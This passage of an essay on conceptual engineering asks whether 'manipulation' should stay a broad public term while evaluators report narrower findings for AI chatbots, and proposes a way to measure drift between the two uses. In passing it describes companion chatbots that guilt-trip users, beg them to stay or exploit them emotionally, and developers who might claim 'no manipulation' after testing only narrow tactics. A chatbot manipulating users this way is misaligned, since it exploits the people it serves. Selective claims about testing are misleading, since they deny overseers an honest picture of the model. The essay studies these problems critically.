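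In 1956, W. B. Gallie offered a reason to keep such words. He called democracy an "essentially contested concept", meaning that people dispute its proper use without end. He thought the disputes could be worthwhile, because rivals who each claim to be the true democrats may push one another to do better. Similarly, Braddon-Mitchell says that if someone accepts an account of democratic decision-making and then concludes that it is a bad way to run a society, she will probably decide that it isn't really democratic. Cappelen could treat this habit as evidence that the word confuses people, while Gallie could treat it as a way of improving the ideal.

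The incentives are reversed with manipulation, because everyone wants to avoid the label. A company that finds its product meets a definition of manipulation has a reason to say that the product isn't "really" manipulative. That argument might improve the definition, but it could also delay changes to the product.

People show no sign of giving up "democracy", which suggests that a campaign to retire "manipulation" would probably fail too. This doesn't refute Cappelen, who recommends that people give up "democracy" but doesn't predict that they will.

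### A broad word in public and narrower findings at work

Eklund (2023), in *Possible Limits of Conceptual Engineering*, points out that even if eliminating a word causes some loss, it may be a loss "we can and should live with". We might avoid most of that loss if the public kept saying "manipulation", while laboratories, regulators and courts used it only as a heading, under which they had to report a narrower finding such as deception.

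In *Why we need to stop saying 'fake news'* (2018), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asks how a judge could choose a sentence if everything from shoplifting to murder were just "crime" in court. The judge couldn't, but people still say "crime", and prosecutors have to specify the offence. The analogy therefore supports keeping a broad term and specifying kinds within it better than it supports abandoning the term. American law on sexual harassment developed similarly. Courts came to distinguish demanding sex in return for benefits at work from making the workplace hostile, and people still use the broad term for both.

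Under this compromise, Nora could complain that the app had manipulated her, and she wouldn't have to classify the wrong herself. An official would read the conversation and might record the wrong as emotional exploitation. The company would know what to change and couldn't be punished on the basis of the word "manipulation" alone. Nora could also complain alongside customers who had faced different tactics.

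The compromise needs a rule for complaints that fit none of the narrower terms. If officials had to discard them, cases like Daphne's would disappear from the records and nobody would know how common they were. Officials could instead put these complaints in a separate category, describe each one in ordinary words, and review the category for signs of a new tactic.

The heading could also make minor findings sound worse than they are. A newspaper that reported only the total from the companion-app study would stigmatize a chatbot that ignored a goodbye as much as one that begged its user to stay. Evaluators can publish separate figures, but people may not read them.

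### Would the two uses drift apart?

The public might use "manipulation" for any influence they disliked, as some people did with "fake news". Evaluators might narrow the term by dropping whatever was hard to measure. The narrowing seems more worrying, because a developer could benefit from it. Suppose a company tests its chatbot for false statements and false deadlines, finds neither, and announces that the chatbot doesn't manipulate people. Users would reasonably take this to cover guilt trips, which the company didn't test for.

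Habgood-Coote has a related worry about definitions of "fake news". When a term attracts so much public concern, anyone who defines it implies that whatever fits the definition is what people should be concerned about. A company that defined manipulation as lying could similarly lead people to think that lying was the only thing to worry about.

The technical and popular uses of some terms already differ. Brown notes that France's law against what people call fake news covers false information during election campaigns, which is broader than most definitions of fake news. European data protection law concerns the handling of personal data, so a company can comply with it and still do things its customers would call an invasion of privacy.

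The popular and legal uses of "sexual harassment" have probably stayed closer together because employees bring complaints in their own words and officials have to respond. Chatbot tests have no comparable check, since developers usually choose the conversations, the raters and the labels.

Researchers could measure the drift. Suppose a panel of ordinary people reads 200 conversations and calls 60 of them manipulative, and the narrower findings cover 51 of those 60, or 85%. Three years later, a new panel reads the same conversations and calls 90 manipulative. The narrower findings still cover only 51, which is now 57%. Because the conversations haven't changed, the public is probably using the word more broadly. Evaluators would then have to decide whether the extra cases deserved a category.

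The panel should also read 200 recent conversations. If the narrower findings covered 85% of what it called manipulative in the old set but only half in the new one, chatbots would probably be using tactics missing from the list. Until evaluators added those tactics, a developer could truthfully report that it had found no deception, but it shouldn't claim to have found no manipulation.
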